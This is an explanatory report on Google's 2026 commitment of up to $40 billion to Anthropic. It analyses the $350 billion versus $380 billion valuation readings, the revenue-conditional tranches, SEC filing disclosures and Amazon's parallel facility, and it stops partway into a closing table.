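# Google's $40 billion commitment to Anthropic: the cash, the valuation and the conditional $30 billion

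## What was announced in April 2026, and by whom

On 24 April 2026, Anthropic said that Google would invest up to $40 billion in the company, with $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain performance targets. Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021, develops the Claude models. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has invested in it since 2023.

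Google owns part of Anthropic and is also its supplier, reseller and competitor. Anthropic pays Google for computing power, including tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for training and running AI models. Google resells Claude to businesses through their Google cloud accounts and keeps a fee. It also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses that Anthropic is trying to sell to. Anthropic acknowledged these overlapping roles in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

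Google's investments already had a large effect on Alphabet's profit before Google invested any of the new money. Roytburg (2026), in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*, reported that nearly half of Alphabet's record $62.6 billion profit for the first quarter of 2026, about $28.7 billion, came from outside its products, mostly from a rise in the value of shares it had not sold.

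### The announcement and its sources

Bloomberg broke the news, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), published at 3:50 p.m. UTC on Friday 24 April, attributed the terms to Anthropic. Google was committing to invest $10 billion "now in cash at a $350 billion valuation" and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. It would also support a significant expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. The $350 billion matched Anthropic's valuation in a February funding round, excluding the money raised in that round. A few outlets, including The Decoder, printed $380 billion, which includes that money.

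Other newsrooms then sought confirmation from the companies. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) credited Bloomberg with the story and added its own confirmation of one point, that the deal expanded an existing arrangement between Anthropic, Google and the chip company Broadcom for more computing capacity. An Anthropic representative confirmed the $10 billion and the conditional $30 billion to the news agency AFP, whose story ran in The Daily Star as *Google may invest $40b in Anthropic*. Anthropic also gave the terms to the payments news site PYMNTS, whose *Google Doubles Down on Anthropic With New $40 Billion Investment* is the only account in this group to include a response from Google, which confirmed Bloomberg's report when asked. The trade publication ITPro contacted both companies but had heard from neither when it published *Google once again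 ramps up funding for Anthropic*.

Many of the articles rely on a single statement by Anthropic, which Google briefly confirmed. This is good evidence for the amounts, since both payer and recipient confirmed them, but weak evidence for nearly everything else. Nobody explained the targets, which different articles call "performance targets", "performance milestones" and "performance benchmarks" with no sign that the writers meant different things. It is also unclear whether "now" means that Google paid the $10 billion immediately. PYMNTS wrote that Google invested it that Friday, whereas Bloomberg wrote that Google was committing to invest it, which could mean paying later.

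Anthropic's statement was even vaguer about computing, but Quartz (2026), following Bloomberg, reported that Google Cloud would provide five gigawatts of capacity over five years. Anthropic's rapid growth gave it a reason to want that capacity. On 6 April, when it announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) said that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

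Neither company appears to have published its own announcement of the investment on 24 April. Anthropic News Monitor (2026), a third party's dated list of posts in Anthropic's newsroom, has only two entries for that day, one on election safeguards and one on a partnership with the Japanese company NEC. The list may have gaps, but it includes Anthropic's 20 April post on its expanded deal with Amazon, so it would probably have included a similar post about Google. The coverage cites no press release or blog post from Google, only its reply to PYMNTS.

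The first document from either company came six days later, on 30 April, when Alphabet (2026) filed its 10-Q, the quarterly report that a listed US company makes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a note on its private investments, Alphabet listed commitments of $10.0 billion of capital for "a future private investment", and $30.0 billion more that depended on operational and financial milestones through 2030. The note does not name Anthropic, but the amounts match Anthropic's statement exactly. The omission also fits a pattern reported in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for the year. Of eighteen business ties, including Google's, only the four with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX were named by both sides.

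Alphabet's note puts its future funding commitments of this type at $1.1 billion at the end of 2025 and $40.7 billion on 31 March 2026, more than three weeks before the deal was announced in late April. If the unnamed company is Anthropic, and it is hard to see which other company it could be, Google made its commitment in the first quarter of the year.

### Shares, stakes and valuations

The terms of the deal are easier to follow with a much smaller company, such as an invented bakery with 120 shares. A share is one unit of ownership, and a stake is the fraction of the shares that one holder owns. The founders have 108 shares, and an early backer has the other 12, a 10% stake.

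The bakery wants to open a second shop, and a new investor offers $120,000. The two sides agree that the business is worth $480,000 before the investment, which is its pre-money valuation. Dividing that by the 120 existing shares gives a price of $4,000 per share, so the bakery issues 30 new shares for the $120,000, bringing the total to 150. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment, or $600,000. The investor's stake is the investment divided by the post-money valuation, which is 20%, the same as 30 of the 150 shares.

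The early backer still has 12 shares, but 12 out of 150 is only 8%. A fall in a holder's percentage because the company has issued new shares to somebody else is called dilution. It need not cost the holder anything. At $4,000 each, the backer's 12 shares were worth $48,000 both before and after the deal, because they are a smaller part of a company that now has an extra $120,000 in the bank.

The investor's stake depends on whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. If the bakery's $480,000 had been the post-money figure, the business would have been worth only $360,000 before the investment, and a share would have cost $3,000. The same $120,000 would then have bought 40 of 160 shares, giving the newcomer 25% of the business instead of 20%.

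Suppose the investor promises up to $360,000, with $120,000 paid at once and two further payments of $120,000, each due when the bakery's yearly sales reach an agreed level. Each payment is called a tranche, and each agreed sales level is a milestone. If sales never reach the first milestone, the investor pays only the first $120,000 and stays at 20%. If they do reach it, the investor pays the next $120,000, and the number of shares it buys depends on the price set by the contract. At the old price of $4,000 a share, the investor gets 30 more shares and owns a third of the company. If the contract uses the current price, and that has doubled to $8,000, the investor gets 15 more shares and owns about 27%. A promise to invest in tranches therefore doesn't fix the investor's final stake.

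### Google's position before April

Google first invested in Anthropic in February 2023, paying $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the Financial Times. ITPro lists a further $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025, which is consistent with the total of "more than $3 billion" in Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company* and in The Decoder's article. The first $10 billion was about three times Google's total previous investment in Anthropic.

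Most of the coverage says Google held about 14% of Anthropic in return for that money. The figure comes from court documents, which are also the usual source for a contractual limit of 15% on Google's stake. Fortune (2026) still gave both figures as current in June 2026, but the 14% dates from at least March 2025, when The New York Times published it. Anthropic has issued many shares since then, including those it sold for $30 billion in February 2026. Each of those sales diluted Google's stake unless Google bought enough shares to maintain it.

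A rough calculation also suggests that the 14% figure was out of date. If Google had owned 14% of a company worth $350 billion, its stake would have been worth $49 billion. Buying $10 billion of new shares would have raised that to $59 billion out of $360 billion, or 16.4%, above the 15% limit. To stay within the limit, Google would have had to start with about 12.6% or less. Either dilution had already reduced its stake to around that level, or the contract left more room than the 15% figure implies. Anthropic's final prospectus gives a much better figure for November 2026, putting Google's stake at 13.4%. According to Lichtenberg, that includes shares Google was buying alongside the listing.

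Google's stake consists of Class N stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as common stock held mainly by strategic business partners, with no voting rights except where the law requires them. Class N shares generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

### What "up to" does in "up to $40 billion"

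Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic described the first $10 billion without any condition. The other $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting targets, and Google would owe none of it if Anthropic missed them all. PYMNTS wrote in its opening sentence that Google "is investing $40 billion", but made clear in the next that part of the sum was conditional.

Alphabet's 10-Q describes funding in "multiple tranches", each of which can fall due without the others, so the total could be anywhere between $10 billion and $40 billion. The April statement alone left open whether the conditional $30 billion could arrive in part. The $40 billion figure is right only as the most Alphabet might have to put in. Alphabet was reporting that maximum in the 10-Q, so it had to count the conditional money in full.

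Amazon made a similarly structured deal the same week. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and perhaps $20 billion more over time, also at a $350 billion valuation. Within five days, Anthropic had announced up to $65 billion from two investors, $15 billion of it unconditional.

### Timeline, February to November 2026

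- February: Anthropic raises $30 billion in its Series G funding round, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion.
- 31 March: Alphabet's commitments by this date include the $10 billion and the conditional $30 billion, as its 10-Q later shows.
- 6 April: Anthropic announces a computing agreement with Google and Broadcom.
- 20 April: Amazon and Anthropic announce $5 billion of new investment and up to $20 billion more.
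- 24 April: Anthropic states the terms of Google's commitment, and Google confirms Bloomberg's report of them.
- 30 April: Alphabet files its 10-Q for the first quarter.
- 28 May: Anthropic raises $65 billion in its Series H round, at $965 billion post-money; GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of six co-leaders.
- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) confidentially submits a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public.
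- 26 October: Anthropic (2026) files the S-1 publicly, with the revenue targets behind Google's funding blacked out in the attached contracts, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, noted.
- 17 November: Anthropic amends the S-1 and estimates a price of $70 to $78 a share.
- 19 November: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange at an offer price of $83 a share.

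## What the $350 billion valuation measures, and why some reports said $380 billion

The $350 billion and $380 billion figures both come from Anthropic's Series G funding round, which closed on 12 February 2026. Investors put in $30 billion, and GIC (2026), which led the round with the investment firm Coatue, gave a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which includes that cash. Subtracting the $30 billion gives the pre-money valuation of $350 billion, at the same share price.

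The Series G investors' stake was $30 billion divided by $380 billion, or 7.9%. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the round included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had committed in November 2025, when Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

The share price is more useful than either total for working out what Google bought. *Anthropic stock*, from Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists most Series G shares at $259.14. At that price, the $350 billion valuation implies about 1.351 billion shares before the round, and the $380 billion valuation implies about 1.466 billion after it. These counts are estimates because the published valuations are rounded. The $259.14 price is not directly comparable with the $83 offer price of November, because a company can split each share into several before it lists.

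### Why nobody paid $350 billion

A headline valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The Series G investors paid $30 billion for less than a tenth of Anthropic, and applying their price to every share gives $380 billion. Forge puts Anthropic's total funding at $118.15 billion, of which $65 billion came from the Series H round in May. That leaves about $53 billion raised through Series G, or 14% of the $380 billion.

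Most of the other shares had cost their owners far less than $259.14. In October 2023 Anthropic sold 35 million shares at $30 each, for $1.05 billion. Forge names Alphabet and Google Ventures as the investors in that round. The same shares were worth about $9.1 billion at the Series G price, but Alphabet could have collected the difference only by finding buyers at that price.

Even within Series G, some investors paid less than others. Forge lists 2.1 million shares at $233.22, exactly 10% below the main price of $259.14, and 13.3 million at $20.93. The $20.93 price also appears in the March 2025, September 2025 and May 2026 rounds, so the shares at that price probably come from an older agreement that let its holders convert a loan or similar investment into shares at a fixed price. The $380 billion valuation counts all of these cheaper shares at $259.14.

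Multiplying one share price by the total number of shares also treats every kind of share as equally valuable. Series G shares are preferred stock, and Forge lists them with a liquidation preference of 1.0x. If Anthropic were sold or wound up, their holders could take back what they had paid before holders of common stock received anything. That protection is worth little when a company is doing well and a lot when it is failing. A share of common stock may therefore be worth less than the $259.14 paid for a share of preferred stock.

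A new valuation can also change the recorded value of an existing stake. Amazon told Fortune that it had marked up its Anthropic holding because of Series G and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock. By the end of June, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That month, Fortune reported estimates that the stake was worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion, based on the Series H price.

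### How the April reports came to disagree

Bloomberg's 24 April story on Bloomberg Law gave $350 billion as Anthropic's February valuation "not including the recent money raised", meaning the $30 billion from Series G.

Other outlets shortened this or left it out. Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) and Axios gave $350 billion without saying what it included. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) called the figure "in line with its February funding round", which is correct, but anyone who looked up that round would have found $380 billion. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* (2026) kept the qualification but described $350 billion as the valuation "before the latest money is counted". In a story about Google's investment, a reader could easily take the latest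 money to be Google's.

The reports that gave $380 billion were using the post-money valuation from Series G. CNBC appears to have done this, since Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic* summarizes its story as saying that Google is investing at Anthropic's "latest $380 billion valuation". Free Press Journal's *Google To Infuse $40 Billion Into Anthropic In Major AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The figure accurately described Anthropic's value at the last price investors had paid, including the cash they invested, but Anthropic had given a different valuation for Google's investment.

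TechCentral.ie's *Google pumps $10bn into AI firm Anthropic* (2026) cited Bloomberg for the deal but wrote that Google's investment valued Anthropic at $380 billion, a figure Bloomberg had not used for the deal. This discrepancy is harder to explain, but the writer may have substituted the better-known number.

At least one site implied a lower valuation. Doolpa's *Google Commits Up to $40B to Anthropic* (2026) called the $350 billion a post-money valuation. That would mean Anthropic was worth $350 billion with Google's $10 billion included and $340 billion without it, less than Series G investors had valued it at before they put in their $30 billion. Doolpa is a minor site and its label conflicts with Bloomberg's account, so the label is probably a mistake.

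### Three readings of "$10 billion at $350 billion"

The $350 billion figure is consistent with two different prices per share. By April, Anthropic already had the Series G money, so it was worth $380 billion at the Series G price. Google may have paid that price, with people using the round's pre-money valuation of $350 billion to describe it. Or Google and Anthropic may have agreed on a new, lower valuation.

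The bakery from the previous section shows the difference. It was worth $480,000 before its investor arrived and $600,000 afterwards, with 150 shares at $4,000 each. Suppose a second investor offers $48,000 "at a $480,000 valuation". If that means the same terms as the first investor got, the price is still $4,000 a share, and the second investor gets 12 shares out of 162, or 7.4%. If it means the bakery is now worth only $480,000, the price is $480,000 divided by 150 shares, or $3,200 a share, and the same money buys 15 shares out of 165, or 9.1%.

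The same arithmetic gives three possible readings of Google's first $10 billion, leaving other investors aside:

- **Reading A:** Google pays the Series G share price. Anthropic is worth $380 billion just before Google's cash arrives.
- **Reading B:** Anthropic is worth $350 billion just before Google's cash arrives, even though it already has the Series G money.
- **Reading C:** Anthropic is worth $350 billion with Google's cash included, and so $340 billion before it.

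| | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before Google's cash | $380 billion | $350 billion | $340 billion |
| Value after Google's cash | $390 billion | $360 billion | $350 billion |
| Price per share | $259.14 | $238.68 | $231.86 |
| Discount to the Series G price | None | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| New shares for Google | 38.6 million | 41.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Stake bought | 2.56% | 2.78% | 2.86% |

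Each share price in the table is Anthropic's value before Google's investment divided by the 1.466 billion shares that existed after Series G. The number of new shares is $10 billion divided by that price, and the stake those shares represent is $10 billion divided by Anthropic's value after the investment.

The stakes differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but that is a lot of money on an investment this large. At the Series G price, the shares Google would get were worth $10.86 billion under reading B and $11.18 billion under reading C, which is $0.86 billion or $1.18 billion more than if Google had paid what the February investors paid.

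### Testing the readings against Amazon's purchase

The best evidence comes from Amazon's $5 billion investment that week, which Business Today, relaying Bloomberg, said was made "at the same valuation" as Google's. If both companies bought on the same terms, what Amazon received should show what the $350 billion meant.

Reading C fits the Amazon reports badly. Bloomberg Law wrote on 21 April that Amazon's deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion "not including the new funding". Reading C would also make the two investors pay different prices at the same valuation. If the $350 billion included Amazon's $5 billion, Anthropic would have been worth $345 billion before the investment, or $235.27 a share. The same calculation gives Google a lower price of $231.86, only because Google was investing more.

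The same Bloomberg story is the main evidence for reading B. In a story about Amazon, "the new funding" most obviously means Amazon's own money, which would make $350 billion Anthropic's value just before Amazon invested. Bloomberg read it that way and inferred that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors, who had invested at a $380 billion valuation. If that reading is right, the inference is sound, because one round's post-money valuation is the natural starting point for the next round's pre-money valuation. A drop from $380 billion to $350 billion would therefore mean cheaper shares.

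Amazon's later filing makes that premise doubtful. EconoTimes reported that Amazon's 10-Q for the second quarter of 2026 recorded two purchases of nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic, $5 billion of Series G and $5 billion of Series H. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* gave the same $10 billion total. Amazon also said that its Series H purchase left $15 billion available under a $20 billion financing facility, an agreement that lets Anthropic draw money up to that limit. The Series H money therefore came out of the $20 billion that Amazon had described in April as possible later funding. That leaves the Series G purchase as the $5 billion that Amazon promised to invest immediately.

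Amazon therefore received Series G stock about two months after the round closed. Investors often join a funding round late on the original terms, which would explain the wording of the April reports. If Amazon's $5 billion and Google's $10 billion were late additions to Series G, the enlarged round raised $45 billion. Its pre-money valuation would still be $350 billion, Anthropic's value before any of the money came in, and its post-money valuation would be $395 billion. Both of Bloomberg's descriptions would then be correct, with "the new funding" meaning all the money raised on Series G terms, but its inference that Amazon got a better price than the February investors would be wrong.

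The Series G label does not prove that Amazon paid $259.14, because Anthropic also sold some Series G shares for less. But Anthropic seems to give each price its own sub-series, such as G-1 or G-4, and no sub-series on Forge's list has the price that reading B or C would require. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, a page that reproduces Forge's data as of 30 April, says Forge takes these details from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out a company's classes of stock. The closest price is $233.22, for sub-series G-4, which is $1.36 more than reading C would require for Google and $5.46 less than reading B would require for either company. Forge counts only about $500 million of stock at that price, a tenth of what Amazon bought.

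The amounts that Forge lists for Series G add up to the $30 billion raised in February, so they seem to leave out Amazon's purchase. The list is good evidence of which prices Anthropic had set for Series G stock, but it does not show which of them Amazon paid.

Reading A also explains the figure more simply, as the pre-money valuation from February. Under reading B, Google and Amazon would each have negotiated a new valuation in the spring and arrived at exactly that number. That would be quite a coincidence, especially since Bloomberg reported that investors had by then offered to buy in at more than $800 billion. The timing also fits reading A, since EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's S-1 describes an agreement with Google from March 2026, and Alphabet's own commitments had jumped by 31 March, less than seven weeks after Series G closed.

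An employee share sale in February provides weaker support. TechBriefly (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that current and former staff could sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, which it said matched the Series G pre-money figure. The money in such a sale goes to the employees, not the company, so there is no new investment to include in the valuation or leave out. If the shares were priced the same as in the Series G, the correct valuation would have been $380 billion. People may already have been using "$350 billion" as a name for the Series G terms, or the employees may have accepted a lower price, which would not be unusual for shares without the protections of preferred stock.

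For Google, reading A is an inference from what Amazon received and from the origin of the $350 billion figure. Anthropic's April statement gave a valuation but no share price or class of stock. Google held Class N stock when Anthropic listed, but it may have bought a different class in the spring, because preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company lists. The lack of votes isn't evidence of a lower price either, because in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except on voting and conversion.

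The S-1's exhibits include financing agreements with Google, but Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in them, as Rijo noted. The S-1 also describes an option for Google to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing price. This option is separate from the first $10 billion, and its price does not depend on the $350 billion valuation.

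## What Anthropic must do to receive the other $30 billion

To receive the conditional $30 billion, Anthropic must reach revenue levels that it has not disclosed. Any money Google spent on its $10 billion share option at the listing would reduce the amount it still had to make available.

### How the condition became clearer

The "performance targets" in Anthropic's April statement could have meant sales, customer numbers, how much of Google's computing power it used, or even how well its models did on tests.

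Alphabet's 10-Q described the conditions more specifically, as operational and financial milestones through 2030, but it did not name Anthropic, so the detail was easy to miss. In June, Fortune still described the $30 billion only as "contingent on milestones". By late July, 董's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report on Alphabet's next 10-Q, gave the milestones and the 2030 date as terms of Google's deal with Anthropic.

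Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October, made public the kind of target the company must meet. According to Rijo, Google's funding depends on revenue targets, and five of the filing's 33 exhibits are financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google.

Revenue covers only the financial half of Alphabet's description. The meaning of "operational" is less clear. It could refer to something like the number of TPUs Anthropic has in use, or Alphabet may have chosen a broad phrase for a condition that is entirely about revenue.

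### The rule that lets Anthropic hide the figures

A company that files an S-1 has to attach its material contracts under Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the non-financial parts of a filing. In US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Subparagraph (iv) of that item lets the company redact a term in such a contract if the term is both not material and something the company treats as private or confidential. The company must mark each redaction, which Anthropic did with three asterisks in square brackets. Until 2019, companies had to ask the SEC for permission to keep such terms confidential. Now they can redact terms without asking first, and the SEC's staff can later ask to see the missing text and the reasons for removing it.

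According to Rijo, Anthropic withheld Google's revenue targets, several conversion prices, the units of computing capacity behind Amazon's funding, and the prices of groups of chips.

Anthropic therefore holds that the figures controlling up to $30 billion of funding are not important to investors. This is defensible because by October only $20 billion of the commitment remained, about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in the Series H round, and Google's share option could use up half of the remainder. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could have missed every target without running short of money.

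The counterargument is that revenue targets running to 2030 would show how much Anthropic and one of its best-informed investors thought the company might earn, which would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to buy the stock in November. But the two companies appear to have agreed the terms by March, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was around $30 billion. By the third quarter that figure had more than doubled, so at least the nearer targets were probably out of date.

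The SEC's staff sometimes challenge a company's judgment about what is material. In a letter of 29 May, they asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX had left out the whole contract, a much bigger omission than redacting figures within one.

### When has Anthropic reached a revenue target?

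Even if Anthropic had published a target, readers would need to know how the contract defines revenue. Suppose Google must provide one tranche once Anthropic's revenue reaches $50 billion, a figure invented for this example. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes reported, and $33.242 billion in the first nine months, so its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion.

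If the contract uses run-rate revenue, Anthropic had passed the $50 billion target by the end of September, because its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. If it uses calendar-year revenue, Anthropic was still almost $17 billion short at that point. At the third-quarter pace, it would reach the target in the last two days of December and finish the year with $50.2 billion. If the contract requires audited annual figures, Google would not have to pay until the auditors had finished their work in 2027.

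How a contract counts sales through resellers could matter too. Cloud companies' marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. A contract could count the full price those customers paid or only what Anthropic kept after the cloud company's fee.

Someone also has to certify that Anthropic has met the target. In financing agreements, a senior officer of the company receiving the money usually signs a certificate when requesting it. The investor can usually check the accounts behind the certificate. This is easier now that Anthropic is listed and has to publish its revenue every quarter.

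### Shares, convertible notes or a loan

Google could provide the money in three main ways: buying new shares, making an ordinary loan that Anthropic would repay with interest, or buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares at a price set by the contract.

An ordinary loan is the least likely possibility. Alphabet reported the commitment in a note on its private investments, alongside other promises to put capital into companies. Google's March agreement also includes an option to buy shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported that any purchase would reduce the funding left under a linked financing agreement by the same amount. This offset makes most sense if the financing agreement is also a way of acquiring shares.

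Whether Google is buying shares or convertible notes is harder to determine. The withheld conversion prices show that some of the financing agreements in the exhibits involve convertible instruments, but Amazon's agreements are among them. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September. By then Alphabet's remaining commitment had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion. If Google had provided that $10 billion, it had either bought shares directly or bought notes that had already converted.

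The share price matters as much as the choice of instrument. Anthropic split each of its shares into ten in September, so the Series G price of $259.14 is equivalent to $25.91 today. If a contract made in March fixed the price at that level, $10 billion would buy about 386 million shares, worth $32 billion at the $83 offer price. If the contract uses the market price on the day, $10 billion would buy about 120 million shares at $83 each.

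Google also has to keep its stake, which was 13.4% at the listing, within its ownership limit, which Cape Fear Advisors gives as 14.99%. Anthropic now has an estimated 17.8 billion shares, based on dividing the Series H valuation by that round's price of $58.90 a share and adding the shares sold in November. On that estimate, buying another $10 billion of stock would take Google to about 14.0% at $83 a share and about 15.2%, above the limit, at $25.91. A $10 billion purchase would exceed the limit at any price below about $30 a share.

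### Who can insist on the money?

"Another $30 billion if Anthropic meets its targets" could describe four different arrangements:

- **A conditional obligation:** once Anthropic meets the target, Google must pay and Anthropic must accept.
- **An option for Google:** Google may invest if it wants to, and Anthropic must accept.
- **An option for Anthropic:** once it meets the target, Anthropic may ask for the money, and Google must then pay.
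- **A statement of intent:** both companies expect the investment to happen, but either can walk away.

The bakery from the first section shows why the difference matters. Suppose it has reached the sales target that triggers its investor's second payment of $120,000, and the contract fixes the price at $4,000 a share, so the payment buys 30 shares. By then a share might be worth $8,000, or only $2,000 if the business has become less profitable.

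| Arrangement | A share is worth $8,000 | A share is worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation | The bakery must sell shares worth $240,000 for $120,000 | The investor must pay $120,000 for shares worth $60,000 |
| Option for the investor | The investor buys | The investor declines |
| Option for the bakery | The bakery does not ask | The bakery asks, and the investor must pay |
| Statement of intent | The bakery can refuse | The investor can refuse |

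In the table, each side looks only at the share price, but a bakery that badly needed cash might ask for the money even when its shares were worth $8,000. If the contract used the current share price instead of a fixed one, neither side would gain at the other's expense, and the bakery would ask for the money when it needed it.

Alphabet reported Google's promise to the SEC as a commitment with a stated amount, and Anthropic filed the financing agreements as exhibits.

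*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) provides the best evidence on who decides whether the remaining money is drawn. Citing Anthropic's final prospectus, it describes the money as financing that Anthropic "could request" from Google, subject to conditions. EconoTimes calls the arrangement a financing facility with a remaining capacity, which is how people usually describe money that the recipient can choose to draw. Both accounts suggest that Anthropic can choose whether to take the money, and that Google must provide it on request if the conditions are met.

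Google could choose whether to buy stock at the listing, because under the S-1 it "may" buy. It had not exercised the option as of early November, but later bought about $10 billion of stock. The conditional $30 billion therefore included up to $10 billion that Google could choose to invest at the listing, while Anthropic could request the rest as it met the conditions.

The April description is therefore incomplete. It now appears that Anthropic could meet all its targets and still not draw all the money, and that Google could provide a third of the total by buying shares at the listing.

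### A late target, unwanted money, a waiver and a listing

If Anthropic misses a target by a month, the consequence depends on how the contract sets deadlines. Anthropic would just receive the money later if the contract says only that revenue must reach a certain level by the end of 2030, but it could lose a tranche if each one has its own deadline. Alphabet's phrase "through 2030" is consistent with either arrangement. Contracts with separate deadlines often include a grace period or let the company catch up later, because neither side gains much from ending a large agreement over a few weeks.

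Anthropic could realistically meet a target when it doesn't want the money. On top of the $131 billion it already had, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales after fees, according to Zinner. The $10 billion still available from Google is about 4% of the combined sum. Under a conditional obligation, Anthropic would have to take the money and issue the shares, diluting its other shareholders. An option to draw would let it decline the money, which it would have a strong reason to do if the contract fixed a price well below the market's.

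The facility may still be useful to Anthropic as insurance. It would be most valuable when other investors have become reluctant, since Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. But a revenue condition weakens that insurance, because if Anthropic's sales fell badly short, it would need the money more and be less likely to qualify for it.

The revenue targets protect Google from having to put more money into a business that is not growing as planned. If Anthropic missed one, Google could normally waive the target and pay anyway, but Anthropic could not demand this. If the arrangement is an option for Anthropic, a waiver would only make the money available, and Anthropic would still have to ask for it.

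Alphabet's remaining commitment fell by $10 billion in the second quarter, which is good evidence that Google provided money but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had met its first revenue target. Anthropic was certainly growing fast enough. Its stated run-rate revenue was $30 billion in early April, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a later figure of $47 billion. But Google could have waived the target, or it could have bought shares in a way that counted against the facility, as it did in November.

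The last case, a stock market listing before 2030, has happened. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the public offering and a private share sale alongside it. Google's agreement continued after the listing, although some agreements with private companies end at that point because the company can then raise money from the public. The two companies had planned for a listing by including the share option, and $10 billion remained available after Google used it.

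It is less clear when Anthropic's right to draw that money ends. Alphabet's 2030 date applies to the milestones, and the deadline for requesting the money could be later. A contract might give Anthropic some months after the end of 2030 to finish its accounts and make the request.

### Amazon's facility depends on computing capacity

Amazon's 10-Q for the first quarter, as Cape Fear Advisors summarized it, described the company's conditional $20 billion as a credit facility that becomes available as milestones for delivering computing capacity are met. Amazon has to deliver that capacity. In April, the commitment had looked much like Google's. According to Augment, CNBC reported that the money depended on "commercial milestones", which sounded like a test of how much Anthropic sells.

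Anthropic therefore cannot get Amazon's money just by selling more Claude subscriptions. If Amazon finishes its data centers late, Anthropic gets both the computing capacity and the funding late, which could be awkward. The arrangement still makes sense, because the money becomes available at about the time Anthropic starts using the capacity and has to start paying for it.

Google's revenue targets make money available after Anthropic has shown that customers will pay for its products. This protects Google better than milestones like Amazon's would if demand for Claude disappoints. Under Amazon's milestones, Anthropic could have a bad year for sales and still gain access to more funding, as long as the data centers opened on time and it met any other conditions in the contract.

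Amazon has little reason to work slowly on the milestone it controls, though in principle it could avoid paying Anthropic that way. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services between May 2026 and April 2036, and Amazon cannot earn that money without providing the computing. Delaying also wouldn't save Amazon the full amount of the funding, because it would forgo the notes or shares it receives in return.

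Google can also affect the milestones for its own investment, though less directly. It resells Claude and supplies some of the computing Anthropic needs to serve customers. If Google delivered TPUs late, Anthropic might have less to sell and miss a revenue target partly as a result. American courts generally do not let a party escape an obligation by wrongfully preventing the other side from meeting a condition. But it would be hard to prove how much revenue a late delivery had cost, especially since Anthropic also buys computing from several other suppliers.

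More is public about the form and duration of Amazon's facility than about Google's. Anthropic can draw Amazon's money by issuing convertible notes or, after a "liquidity event" such as a listing, common stock. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public. With a listing on 19 November 2026, it would expire in May 2029, more than a year before the last date for Google's milestones.

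Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds. Its Series H purchase reduced the amount left in its facility, just as Google's purchase at the listing reduced the amount left in Google's. Each investor could use up part of its conditional commitment by buying shares, without waiting for Anthropic to request the money.

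## How much Google has paid, and at what price

By 20 November 2026, Google had paid Anthropic $30 billion of its $40 billion commitment, in three payments of $10 billion. The first was probably at the Series G share price and the second at the Series H price. Google made the third when Anthropic listed on the stock market, at $83 a share. The remaining $10 billion is still conditional.

| Payment | When | Price per share | Shares bought | Left of the $40 billion |
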